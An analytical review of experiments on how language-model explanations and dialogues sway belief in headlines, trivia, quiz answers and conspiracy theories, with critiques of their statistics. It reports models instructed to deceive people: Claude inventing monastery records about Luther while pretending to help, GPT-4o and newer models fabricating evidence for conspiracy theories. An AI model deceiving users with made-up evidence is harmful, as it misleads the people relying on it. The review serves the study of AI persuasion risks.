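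Danry and colleagues suggest that people accept a verdict on trivia without needing reasons because trivia matters less to them, whereas news is more personal. They also found that people rated their knowledge lower on false trivia (2.25 on a five-point scale) than on false headlines (2.71), which may have made a trivia verdict easier to accept without an explanation. GPT-3's trivia explanations were also often weak. For example, the deceptive explanation for the Streep claim repeated that she hadn't won an Academy Award and added that she had one nomination.

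None of these accounts has much support yet, because headlines and trivia may not differ in this respect. The effect is significant for headlines and not for trivia, but that doesn't mean the difference between them is significant. A rough test of that difference, using the printed coefficients and standard errors, gives p-values of about 0.11 and 0.13. The trivia results give some reason to doubt that explanations always add to the effect of a verdict, but they don't show that explanations work differently for news.

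The two versions report different sample sizes because the 2025 paper covers only the headlines, which 589 people rated 20 each, for 11,780 ratings. The preprint also includes a trivia group, whose 610 people gave another 12,200. The preprint's abstract gives 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, but its two groups add up to 1,199 participants and 23,980 ratings. One passage in the 2025 paper gives 23,840 ratings from 589 people, which would be about 40 each and appears to be left over from the preprint. The headline coefficients are identical in both versions, so they count as one experiment, not a replication.

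The 2025 paper contains other slips. It reports that deceptive explanations lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points from people's first ratings. The F statistic given for this drop is −36, but F can't be negative. The main regression does not depend on that test. The team has published its data and code, so other researchers could check the doubtful figures.

### Whether deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones

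The claim in the title comes from a different regression. For each person and headline, the researchers took the absolute difference between the first and the second rating, which ignores the direction of the change. They then compared the average change after honest and after deceptive explanations, using only the 300 people who saw explanations. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines (p < 0.0001) and by 0.29 points more on false ones (p = 0.003). The reference category is an honest explanation of the same kind of headline, which changed ratings by 0.54 points on true headlines and 0.39 on false ones. (In the printed table the columns are labeled "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", but the numbers of ratings, 2,336 and 3,664, match the false and true headlines.)

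Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues preregistered their main analysis, but they mark this comparison as not preregistered. In the abstract in *mitmedialab/deceptive-AI*, the release of the study's data and code, they claim only that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than wrong verdicts given without explanations, and they don't compare deceptive explanations with honest ones.

The larger problem is that the measure favors whichever explanation has more room to move the rating. Suppose someone rates a false headline at 2, "probably false". If the AI then explains that the headline is false, the rating can fall by at most one point, to 1, but if it explains that the headline is true, the rating can rise by up to three points, to 5. If both explanations are equally persuasive and each moves the person a quarter of the way towards its verdict, the honest one changes the rating by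 0.25 and the deceptive one by 0.75. By the researchers' measure, the deceptive explanation would look three times as persuasive.

This happens whenever people's first ratings tend to be right, because a wrong verdict then usually contradicts them and a correct one confirms them. Someone who believes a false headline and first rates it 4 has more room to move toward the correct verdict than toward the wrong one. The bias in the average therefore depends on people's first ratings.

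The paper doesn't print the average first ratings, but its other numbers put them within narrow ranges. For false headlines, the average rating after an honest explanation was 1.61 and the average change was 0.39, so the average first rating was at most 2.00. After a deceptive explanation, the average rating was 2.64 and the average change was 0.68, so the average first rating was at least 1.96. People gave their first ratings before seeing either explanation, so the two first-rating averages should be about equal, at about 2.0. The same reasoning puts the average first rating for true headlines between 3.23 and 3.30. These narrow ranges also mean that people hardly ever moved away from the AI's verdict.

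The next table uses starting points of 2.0 and 3.3. The room is the distance from each starting point to the end of the scale that matches the verdict.

| Headline | Explanation | Room | Average change | Share of the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Honest ("FALSE") | 1.0 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False | Deceptive ("TRUE") | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |
| True | Honest ("TRUE") | 1.7 | 0.54 | 32% |
| True | Deceptive ("FALSE") | 2.3 | 0.94 | 41% |

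On false headlines, honest explanations moved people a larger share of the distance they could have moved, so the advantage of deceptive explanations disappears. On true headlines, deceptive explanations are still ahead, but they argued for "FALSE" while honest ones argued for "TRUE", and people seem to have accepted "FALSE" more readily. Explanations for "FALSE" moved people 39% of the possible distance when honest and 41% when deceptive. Explanations for "TRUE" moved them 32% when honest and 23% when deceptive. Deceptive explanations were therefore never clearly more persuasive than honest ones for the same verdict.

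The change can also be measured in log-odds, as Recchia and colleagues did, if a rating is treated as a probability, so that 2.0 becomes 25%. On false headlines, honest explanations moved the average by 0.62 and deceptive ones by 0.73, which is nearly equal. On true headlines, honest explanations moved it by 0.51 and deceptive ones by 0.97, which is still a clear gap. Calculations from averages are rough in any case, because people with different first ratings had different amounts of room to move.

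Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations are more persuasive for the same reasons that false news spreads faster, such as novelty and emotional content. That is hard to reconcile with the results for people who saw only verdicts. If they started from the same averages, a wrong verdict moved their ratings of true headlines by about 0.7 points and a correct one by about 0.3. Nearly all of the 0.40-point gap on true headlines was therefore present without any explanation that could be novel or emotional.

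The regression doesn't correct for any of this. Its only predictor is whether the explanation was deceptive, so it leaves out the first rating. The standard errors do allow for each person giving 20 ratings and for many people rating the same headline. Such standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, though, and there were only 11 false headlines. Whether the explanation was deceptive accounted for only 2% of the variation in how far people's ratings moved on false headlines, and 4% on true ones.

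The team's pilot had a different result. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) asked 128 people to judge 14 headlines, again with explanations from GPT-3. The team scored the accuracy of each rating from 0% to 100% by how close it was to the truth.

| Pilot | Before | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
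|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |

In the pilot, deceptive explanations moved people further on false headlines (37 points against 17), and honest ones moved them further on true headlines (31 points against 11). Averaged over both kinds of headline, each type of explanation moved people about 24 points. The true headlines are the fairer test, because people started close to the middle of the scale and had similar room to move in both directions. On those headlines, however, deceptive explanations moved people further in the larger experiment. Both experiments used small sets of headlines, so the result may depend on which headlines and texts the researchers chose.

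In the pilot, the researchers also told some people that the explanations came from a human fact-checker and others that they came from an AI. Average accuracy was 56.1% in the first group and 57.6% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

A fair test would compare people with the same first rating, or use claims about which people are undecided. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a study of persuasion in dialogue, participants picked a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, so their ratings had similar room to rise or fall. The researchers chose this design for a different reason, to avoid comparing believers with sceptics. The published headline data would allow a regression that includes the first rating.

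The estimated starting points can also be used to estimate how accurate the AI must be for its help to improve on people's own judgment. Discernment in the first ratings was about 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. Based on the average final ratings in the table, bare verdicts improve on that when they are right more than about 63% of the time, and verdicts with explanations when they are right more than about 65%. The threshold was only 35% in the experiment by Si and colleagues, whose participants were close to chance without help. People who read news headlines already have some idea which ones are true, so they have more to lose from bad advice.

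### When the argument doesn't hold together

Danry and colleagues also tested whether faulty logic makes a deceptive explanation less persuasive. They call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true, so a valid explanation can still contain false facts. They coded the deceptive explanations of four false headlines as valid and those of the other seven as invalid.

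The explanation for the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline is invalid, because Planned Parenthood could run a bus tour without announcing an event of that name. The explanation for the false headline "Fauci Awarded Nobel Peace Prize" was also invalid. GPT-3 wrote that Anthony Fauci, the American government scientist, had been honored for his research on H.I.V., which doesn't mean he won that prize. Other explanations were valid, such as the one for a headline that Michelle Obama thinks she and her husband deserve seats on the Supreme Court. GPT-3 wrote that she had made "that exact prediction" at a fundraiser, and if she had, the headline would be more or less true.

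The paper reports a coefficient of −0.35 for invalid deceptive explanations on false headlines (p = 0.02). The reference category is a false headline with a correct verdict and a valid explanation, so −0.35 is the effect of invalid logic on deceptive explanations minus its effect on honest ones. Invalid logic made honest explanations slightly less effective, raising belief in false headlines by 0.12. For deceptive explanations, the net effect of invalid logic was 0.12 − 0.35 = −0.23, which lowered the average rating from 2.58 to 2.35. On true headlines, the average rating with deceptive explanations was almost the same whether the logic was valid (2.48) or invalid (2.46).

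The true effect on false headlines may be larger. Danry and colleagues write that they limited this analysis to people who saw explanations, but the table includes all 11,780 ratings, almost half of them from people who saw only a verdict. The averages fit fairly well if the researchers' code counted every bare verdict as valid. If so, the average rating was 2.35 after an invalid explanation, about the same as after a bare wrong verdict (2.39). The average for all deceptive explanations of false headlines was 2.64, so the four valid ones would have averaged a little over 3.1. This is a reconstruction, and only rerunning the analysis could confirm it. If it is right, a deceptive explanation of a false headline adds to the effect of a bare verdict only when its argument is valid.

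Even then, logic may not be the cause. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so valid and invalid explanations always came with different headlines. The invalid group included claims that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo and that the Biden administration was begging Trump for the nuclear codes. The valid group included the claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it, which is easier to believe. People may have rejected the absurd headlines regardless of the explanation, and GPT-3 may have been less able to write a sound argument for them. To separate the effect of logic from that of plausibility, researchers would need a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline.

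The coding is also looser than the definition of validity. For a headline that Putin had bombed a villa in Ukraine owned by Biden, GPT-3 wrote that bombs had hit a road near the village where the villa stood. The researchers coded this explanation as valid, even though it describes a strike on a nearby road and not on the villa.

In the preprint, the researchers also measured logic in another way, by having GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, estimate from 0 to 1 how likely the public would be to think that each premise supports the verdict. On false headlines, explanations with higher scores moved belief further towards "true", by 1.26 points over the full range of the score. On true headlines, the net effect was only −0.10. How believable the premises were on their own had no clear effect. These results agree with the main finding, but the analysis was exploratory and relied on a model's estimate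 of what people would think.

Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could protect them from deceptive explanations, but nobody in the experiment received such training. It would help most with explanations like the one about the bus tour, and least with a valid argument based on an invented fact.

### Reflection, trust and knowledge

To find traits that make people harder to mislead, the researchers gave each participant three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People who did well on the test were better at spotting false news in earlier research, but in this experiment scores made no significant difference to how people responded to wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. Three questions are a coarse measure, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Danry and colleagues mention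 that the best reasoners may already have been close to their limit, which seems unlikely because average discernment after deceptive explanations was below zero.

Trust in the AI mattered more. People whose trust was one standard deviation above average rated false headlines 0.32 points higher than people with average trust after a wrong verdict with no explanation, and 0.35 points higher after a deceptive explanation. The paper correctly concludes that trust played no role in the extra effect of explanations, but trusting people still followed deceptive explanations more. The researchers asked about trust only at the end, so the experiment can't show that trust came first. People may have reported trusting the AI because they had gone along with it.

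After a deceptive explanation, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it about as much as everyone else, or very slightly less. Danry and colleagues report that these people were, if anything, more likely to believe it (0.18, p = 0.02), and suggest overconfidence as a reason. But 0.18 is only one of four coefficients that apply to such a person. The others are −0.11, −0.07 and −0.05, and the four sum to −0.05. The 0.18 does show that knowledge gave less protection after a deceptive explanation than after a wrong verdict without an explanation, where the sum is −0.16.

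Self-rated knowledge still helped on true headlines. After a deceptive explanation, people whose self-rated knowledge was one standard deviation above average rated true headlines 0.21 points higher than people with average self-rated knowledge did. However, participants rated their knowledge of each topic only after they had rated the headline and seen the AI's reply, so reading a fluent explanation may have made them feel better informed.

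## Conversations in which a model argues for a true or a false claim

In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, people read one short explanation per headline and could not question it, whereas chatbot users can ask follow-up questions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) includes a chat about whether "Luther" was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. It was his last name, but the researchers had told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to argue for the wrong answer. Claude wrote that historical documents listed him as Luther Martin. When the quiz taker asked which documents, Claude named a register at the monastery in Erfurt that recorded him as "Brother Luther" and some early letters he had signed "Luther", both apparently made up.

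In a conversation, a model can respond to a person's doubts, which a written explanation can't do, and it can make many more claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people. The standard version wrote about 1,250 words per conversation, while each person wrote about 120. A person's questions can also weaken the model's case for a false claim, because the model has to stay consistent from one turn to the next and sometimes fails.

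None of the experiments in this section compared a conversation with a written explanation that made the same arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested 420 students on reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and selected for each student a question they had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average). Students then either chatted with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, which argued for a wrong answer, or saw only a one-line hint that the wrong answer was correct. After the chat, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after the hint. Confidence moved 39 points towards the wrong answer after the chat and 20 after the hint. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about half of the shift in confidence, compared with about 70% of the effect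 on news headlines. Longer chats did not persuade more people. The chat added reasons as well as dialogue, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the dialogue contributed.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people on Prolific, 888 to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 to act as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

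For each question, the software chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer. The prompt described the task to Claude as a role-play to which the quiz taker had consented, allowed Claude to lie, and instructed it always to pretend that it was guiding the quiz taker towards the right answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

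In a follow-up, the researchers replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 and recruited new quiz takers, some of whom again worked alone. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the difference from working alone in brackets.

| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
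| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Both models lowered accuracy more with bad advice than they raised it with good advice. This seems to agree with Danry and colleagues' claim that deceptive explanations influence people more, but the same objection applies, because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. People who worked alone got 70% right, so good advice could add at most 30 points and bad advice could take away 70. Claude's good advice closed 41% of the gap to a perfect score, and its bad advice removed 22% of the correct answers. For DeepSeek, the figures are 34% and 23%. Liu and colleagues mention this limit and suggest that future quizzes use questions that about half of people get right.

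Whether Claude's good or bad advice had the larger effect also depends on which questions are included. On 12 of the 54 questions, more than 90% of the people who worked alone were right. Without those 12, good advice added 15.3 points and bad advice took away 10.9. The researchers also repeated the analysis without the forecasting questions, for which the persuaders saw recent trends because nobody yet knew the answers. In that analysis, good advice added about 14 points and bad advice took away about 19.

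Claude also persuaded people more often than the paid humans did. People chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. For right answers, the rates were 89% and 85%. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally", and people who saw more of these words were more likely to agree. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the wording.

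### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

Each participant in the experiments by Costello and colleagues named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. In three of the four experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence whichever side it argued. An automated check with web access rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the model argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the truth.

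The four experiments included 3,996 Americans. The first version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* covered the 2,724 who talked with GPT-4o, and the revision added 1,272 who talked with one of four newer models. The table shows the average change in belief, in points. One of the newer models, GPT-5.2, mostly didn't follow the instruction to argue for the conspiracy theory, so its results come later.

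| Model | Argued against the theory | Argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

GPT-4o moved people towards the theory and away from it by amounts that did not differ significantly, with or without safeguards. The newer models moved people further, but Claude moved them more towards the theory than away from it, and Gemini did the reverse. Only about 160 people talked with each newer model in each direction, so these differences are uncertain. On average, the results don't support the claim that either truth or falsehood persuades more.

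Adjusting for how far people could move in each direction makes little difference, though it slightly favors the false side. In the experiment without safeguards, people's belief in the theory started at about 55 out of 100, leaving 45 points above and 55 below. GPT-4o moved them 30% of the possible distance when it argued for the theory and 22% when it argued against it.

When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing such large changes of mind. The scale could explain part of the difference, because someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. With an average starting score of 55, more people probably started above 60 than below 40.

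Every participant had a conversation about the theory. The researchers left out a control group because earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. The comparison between the two directions doesn't depend on a control group, but the estimated size of each change does.

With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, people rated its arguments for the theory 4.11 out of 5 for strength and its arguments against the theory 3.84. They also said they had learned more from the arguments for it. People who trusted AI more were easier to mislead, as in the headline experiment, but in these conversations they were also easier to correct.

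After the misleading conversations, the researchers told people that the AI might have used false information, and a new instance of GPT-4o then rebutted its claims. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released by aircraft, to control people's behavior. That rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell to 10% after the correction. Average belief also ended lower than it started, by 5.8 points in the experiment without safeguards. Participants gave their final rating right after the correction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. The correction also combined an admission of deception with specific rebuttals, and people misled by an ordinary chatbot would usually get neither.

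Changes in people's beliefs also did not always match changes in what they would say publicly. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

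### Telling the model to use only true claims

In the remaining experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and removed the permission to invent evidence. Arguments for the conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points, about 60% less than the 11.9 points for standard GPT-4o. Arguments against it lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly different from the earlier 12.9.

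GPT-4o largely followed the rule. An automated fact-checker rated as false 22.8% of the claims standard GPT-4o made for the theories, and the rule reduced this to 5.9%.

The rule worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, GPT-4o did argue for the theory, but it raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the earlier effect. Costello and colleagues write that the rule worked largely through the conversations where GPT-4o didn't comply. By these figures, though, weaker persuasion accounts for about 4 of the 7 points lost, and non-compliance for about 3.

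GPT-4o could still mislead people with mostly true facts by emphasizing suggestive details or leaving out context. A fact-checker who tests each sentence separately would miss much of this. Even without the rule, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, about the same as its overall average. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, although only 41% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

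The comparison with standard GPT-4o has weaknesses. The researchers recruited a new sample instead of randomly assigning people to a model with or without the rule, and the new sample's average age was 48 instead of 59. Age had no reliable link with how far people moved, so the age difference probably matters little. The first version's abstract describes all three GPT-4o experiments as preregistered, but the revision says that this experiment had no registration of its own and calls its results exploratory. The researchers also changed two things at once by requiring the model to be accurate and withdrawing its permission to lie.

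GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such a rule. Its prompt, the same one the other newer models received, allowed it to invent evidence, but it argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. This shows that a developer can build the restriction into a model, which matters because someone who wants to mislead people would not put a truthfulness rule in the prompt.

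The truthfulness rule probably does less to prevent errors that a model doesn't recognize, because a model that mistakes a false claim for a true one would repeat it despite the rule. GPT-4o could avoid false claims about conspiracy theories because it could usually identify which claims were false.

### When people already feel sure

Jones and colleagues varied how confident people were before the model argued with them. Students first answered 30 questions and got about half of them right. Each then had five conversations with GPT-4.5, which was told to persuade them of an assigned answer and was allowed to use false information. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's first answer. In the first two experiments, which had 251 students in total, that conversation was about a question the student felt unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%.

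On these questions, arguments for wrong and right answers were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded 82% of students when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one. Confidence moved 37 points in the first case and 29 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The second experiment also found no difference. This comparison tests the claim by Danry and colleagues more fairly than their own data allow, because people started with similarly low confidence in both cases. It doesn't support an advantage for deception.

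Arguments for the true answer did better when people felt sure of their first answer. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer when the adviser disagreed with them.

| Adviser and setting | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, unsure students, last conversation | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5, confident students, first conversation | 84% | 57% |
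| GPT-5, confident adults, last conversation | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant, confident adults, last conversation | 65% | 33% |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which 263 adults from Prolific took advice from GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, or from another participant. The truth had a 15-point advantage with GPT-5, which was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and its advantage with human advisers was significant (p = 0.001). Human advisers were least convincing when they argued for a false answer they had rejected, succeeding 26% of the time.

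Jones and colleagues suggest that unsure people know too little to notice false statements. Another cause may be that the model has trouble defending some wrong answers. For the GPT-5 experiment, the researchers dropped the six questions on which the model had most often conceded to the participant. The advantage for the truth was then smaller than in the first conversations with GPT-4.5. This would be expected if concessions had caused part of the advantage, but the model and the participants had also changed.

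In conversations where students did not learn the correct answers, GPT-4.5 persuaded them of right answers 81% of the time and wrong answers 48% of the time, both on questions where they were confident. With one-line hints, it succeeded 25% of the time with right answers and 32% with wrong ones. Arguing for an answer seems to give the truth an advantage that a bare verdict can't. However, each student heard only right answers or only wrong ones in the first four conversations, so growing trust or distrust could have contributed to the difference.

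### Repeated bad advice

Jones and colleagues also used the five conversations to test whether people learn to ignore a model that has been wrong. GPT-4.5 had argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier conversations with some students, and for the right answer in all four with others. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right in the last conversation, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. When they didn't see the answers, the figures were 90% and 89%.

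The researchers repeated this with the 420 students who were about 95% sure of a correct answer, and randomly assigned them to see the correct answers or not. Among students who chatted with GPT-4.5 and saw the answers, the model talked 67% out of their correct answer if its record was good and 21% if its record was bad. Among those who didn't see the answers, it talked 38% out of their correct answer if its record was good and 48% if it was bad, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust started high and fell only when people saw proof of errors. People who ask a chatbot about a claim they can't judge rarely see such proof.

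People who know more about the subject may notice some errors on their own. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people who worked alone got 70% right. Agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points over the whole quiz, while agreement with its right answers hardly changed. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, their agreement with Claude on later questions was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.

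Even people who learned that the adviser was unreliable could not tell why. After the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen the correct answers rated two explanations for why the adviser was always wrong. They gave honest mistakes 5.7 out of 7, and they gave instructions to mislead them, which was the true explanation, 5.9.

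## Model fact-checks of headlines, in survey experiments and on social media

In the quiz by Liu and colleagues and in the conspiracy experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue. No one gives that instruction when a person pastes a headline into a chatbot, and the answer may be right, wrong or undecided. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested this situation in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They asked ChatGPT about 40 real political headlines, kept every answer, including the mistakes, and measured how the answers changed people's beliefs. The final version appeared in *PNAS* in December 2024, but the answers date from January 2023, when ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5 that is no longer available.

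### ChatGPT's answers to 40 headlines

Twenty of the headlines were true and came from outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News. The other twenty were false and came from the fact-checking site Snopes. In each set, half the headlines favored Democrats and half favored Republicans. The researchers asked ChatGPT about each headline once, without naming the outlet, in the words of an ordinary user who had seen the claim and wanted to know whether it was likely to be true. Three of the researchers then sorted the answers into "true", "false" and "unsure".

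ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true and four false and remaining unsure about 13. In a typical unsure answer, it wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that it did worse because the true headlines were more recent than the false ones and so less likely to be in its training data.

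The researchers used quotas to match their 2,159 American participants to the population by age, gender, race, education and party. They asked one group whether they believed each headline, yes or no. They asked a separate group whether they would share it, because asking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's answer under each one, some could click to reveal that answer, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

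Without help, people believed true headlines 39 percentage points more often than false ones. The table shows how each kind of help changed this gap, called discernment, and the corresponding gap in sharing.

| Shown with the headline | Change in discernment, belief | Change in discernment, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| Button that reveals the answer | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
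| Fact-check written by a person | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

Only the changes in the last row are statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.5-point drop runs from −10.0 to +0.9, so the drop could be due to chance, but any benefit would probably be very small. With equal numbers of true and false headlines, accuracy is 50% plus half the discernment, so people were right about 70% of the time without help, 67% with ChatGPT's answers and 79% with the human fact-checks.

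### Why spotting false headlines did not help

ChatGPT recognized nine out of ten false headlines but did not improve participants' discernment. To help explain why, the table gives the change in belief for each combination of headline and answer, taken from the researchers' regression, which adjusts for age and education. Its last column multiplies each change by the share of the 20 true or 20 false headlines to which it applies.

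| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "False" | 18 | +2.9 points | +2.6 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.9 points | +1.0 |
| True | "True" | 3 | +4.9 points | +0.7 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 points | +0.8 |
| True | "False" | 4 | −12.0 points | −2.4 |

Belief in false headlines rose by 3.6 points on average and belief in true ones fell by 0.9, which together make up the 4.5-point loss.

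ChatGPT's 18 correct answers on false headlines did not reduce people's belief in those headlines. (Belief rose by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance.) Belief had room to fall, since a rough calculation from the printed regression suggests that unaided people believed about 30% of the false headlines. The human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines either. Most of their effect came from raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points. In this experiment, then, a fact-check helped mainly by confirming true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of the twenty true ones.

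Higher accuracy alone might not have improved discernment much. If ChatGPT had been right about every headline, and each right answer had moved people as far as right answers did here, belief would have risen by 4.9 points on true headlines and 2.9 on false ones. Discernment would have gained only 2 points, with a margin of error from about −5 to +9. This calculation may underestimate the effect of a better model, because it rests on three confirmed headlines and because people who had just read a series of unsure answers may have given less weight to the clear ones.

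The 18-point gain is also not evidence that people listen to humans more than to machines. Participants in that condition knew only that they would see fact-checking information, while the others knew that theirs came from ChatGPT. Each human fact-check opened with a plain and correct statement that the claim was true or false. It also indicated whether the publisher was trustworthy, which ChatGPT could not do because it did not have the publisher's name. The researchers added this condition at the request of reviewers and collected its data between March and June 2024, a year after the rest, so participants were not randomly assigned to see either human or ChatGPT fact-checks.

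Another weakness is that the sample includes only the minority of participants who passed an attention check, which required them to answer "yes" to a made-up headline about a yellow sky. More than half of the people in every belief group failed, though the failure rates did not differ significantly between the control group and the two ChatGPT groups.

### What people do with "unsure"

When the model gave an unsure answer about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by 9.1 points (p = 0.03, before adjusting for age and education). Willingness to share those headlines rose by 9.8 points (p = 0.05). DeVerna and colleagues did not expect this, because earlier research had found that people can take an uncertain fact-check as a sign that the claim is false, and that a language model's expressions of uncertainty can make people more accurate.

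One possible reason is that ChatGPT called 22 of the 40 headlines false and only three true, so people could rarely expect a more favorable answer than "unsure." Someone who doubts a headline and then reads that it is possible may take this as mild support. The experiment can't confirm this, and only two false headlines received an unsure answer, so the wording of either headline could account for much of the effect. The evidence is firmer for the 13 true headlines that received an unsure answer, which left belief almost unchanged.

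ChatGPT's accuracy also depends on how its "unsure" answers are counted. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of these data, counted them as wrong, as DeVerna and colleagues had done, and found an accuracy of 52%, well below that of unaided people. But a reader who accepted every "false" verdict and treated all other headlines as true would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly, or 85%. Participants couldn't use the answers this way because nobody had told them that headlines marked "unsure" were usually true. Prompts that forced ChatGPT to choose between "true" and "false" did not raise its overall accuracy.

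The clearest harm came when ChatGPT called a true headline false, after which belief in the headline fell by 12.8 points in the raw figures (p < 0.001). ChatGPT made these errors itself, whereas Danry and colleagues planted the errors in their experiment. Plain correct answers raised belief less, though willingness to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed rose by 11.1 points (p = 0.02).

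### Readers who chose to look

In the belief group, people with the button revealed about 22 of the 40 answers on average. About half of them revealed nearly all the answers, and the rest only a handful. They revealed answers for true and false headlines about equally often.

When ChatGPT correctly called a false headline false, people who opened its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who left it closed. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share every type of headline. Because people chose whether to look, these differences don't show that the answers misled them. Someone inclined to believe a headline may click to have it confirmed, and then ignore the answer. DeVerna and colleagues consider this likely, and the average for the whole group supports them, since offering the button changed discernment by only 0.3 points. The result is still discouraging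 for voluntary fact-checking tools, because the people who used this one most readily seemed to be those already leaning towards belief, and a correct answer did not change their minds.

### Newer chatbots in experiments

PsyPost, a psychology news site, quotes DeVerna as saying that the study used an outdated version of ChatGPT and showed people a single response, so results may differ with other models or in conversation. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with a live chatbot about headlines from the previous six months. Its results differ from those of DeVerna and colleagues on whether a chatbot helps people tell true headlines from false ones, but wrong verdicts again significantly changed beliefs. The researchers suggest the results may differ because their chatbot could search the web, their headlines were all recent,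 and people could ask it as much as they liked instead of reading a screenshot. Since all three changed at once, the experiment can't show which mattered. Web search seems the most likely reason, because it addresses the problem that left ChatGPT unsure about 13 true headlines.

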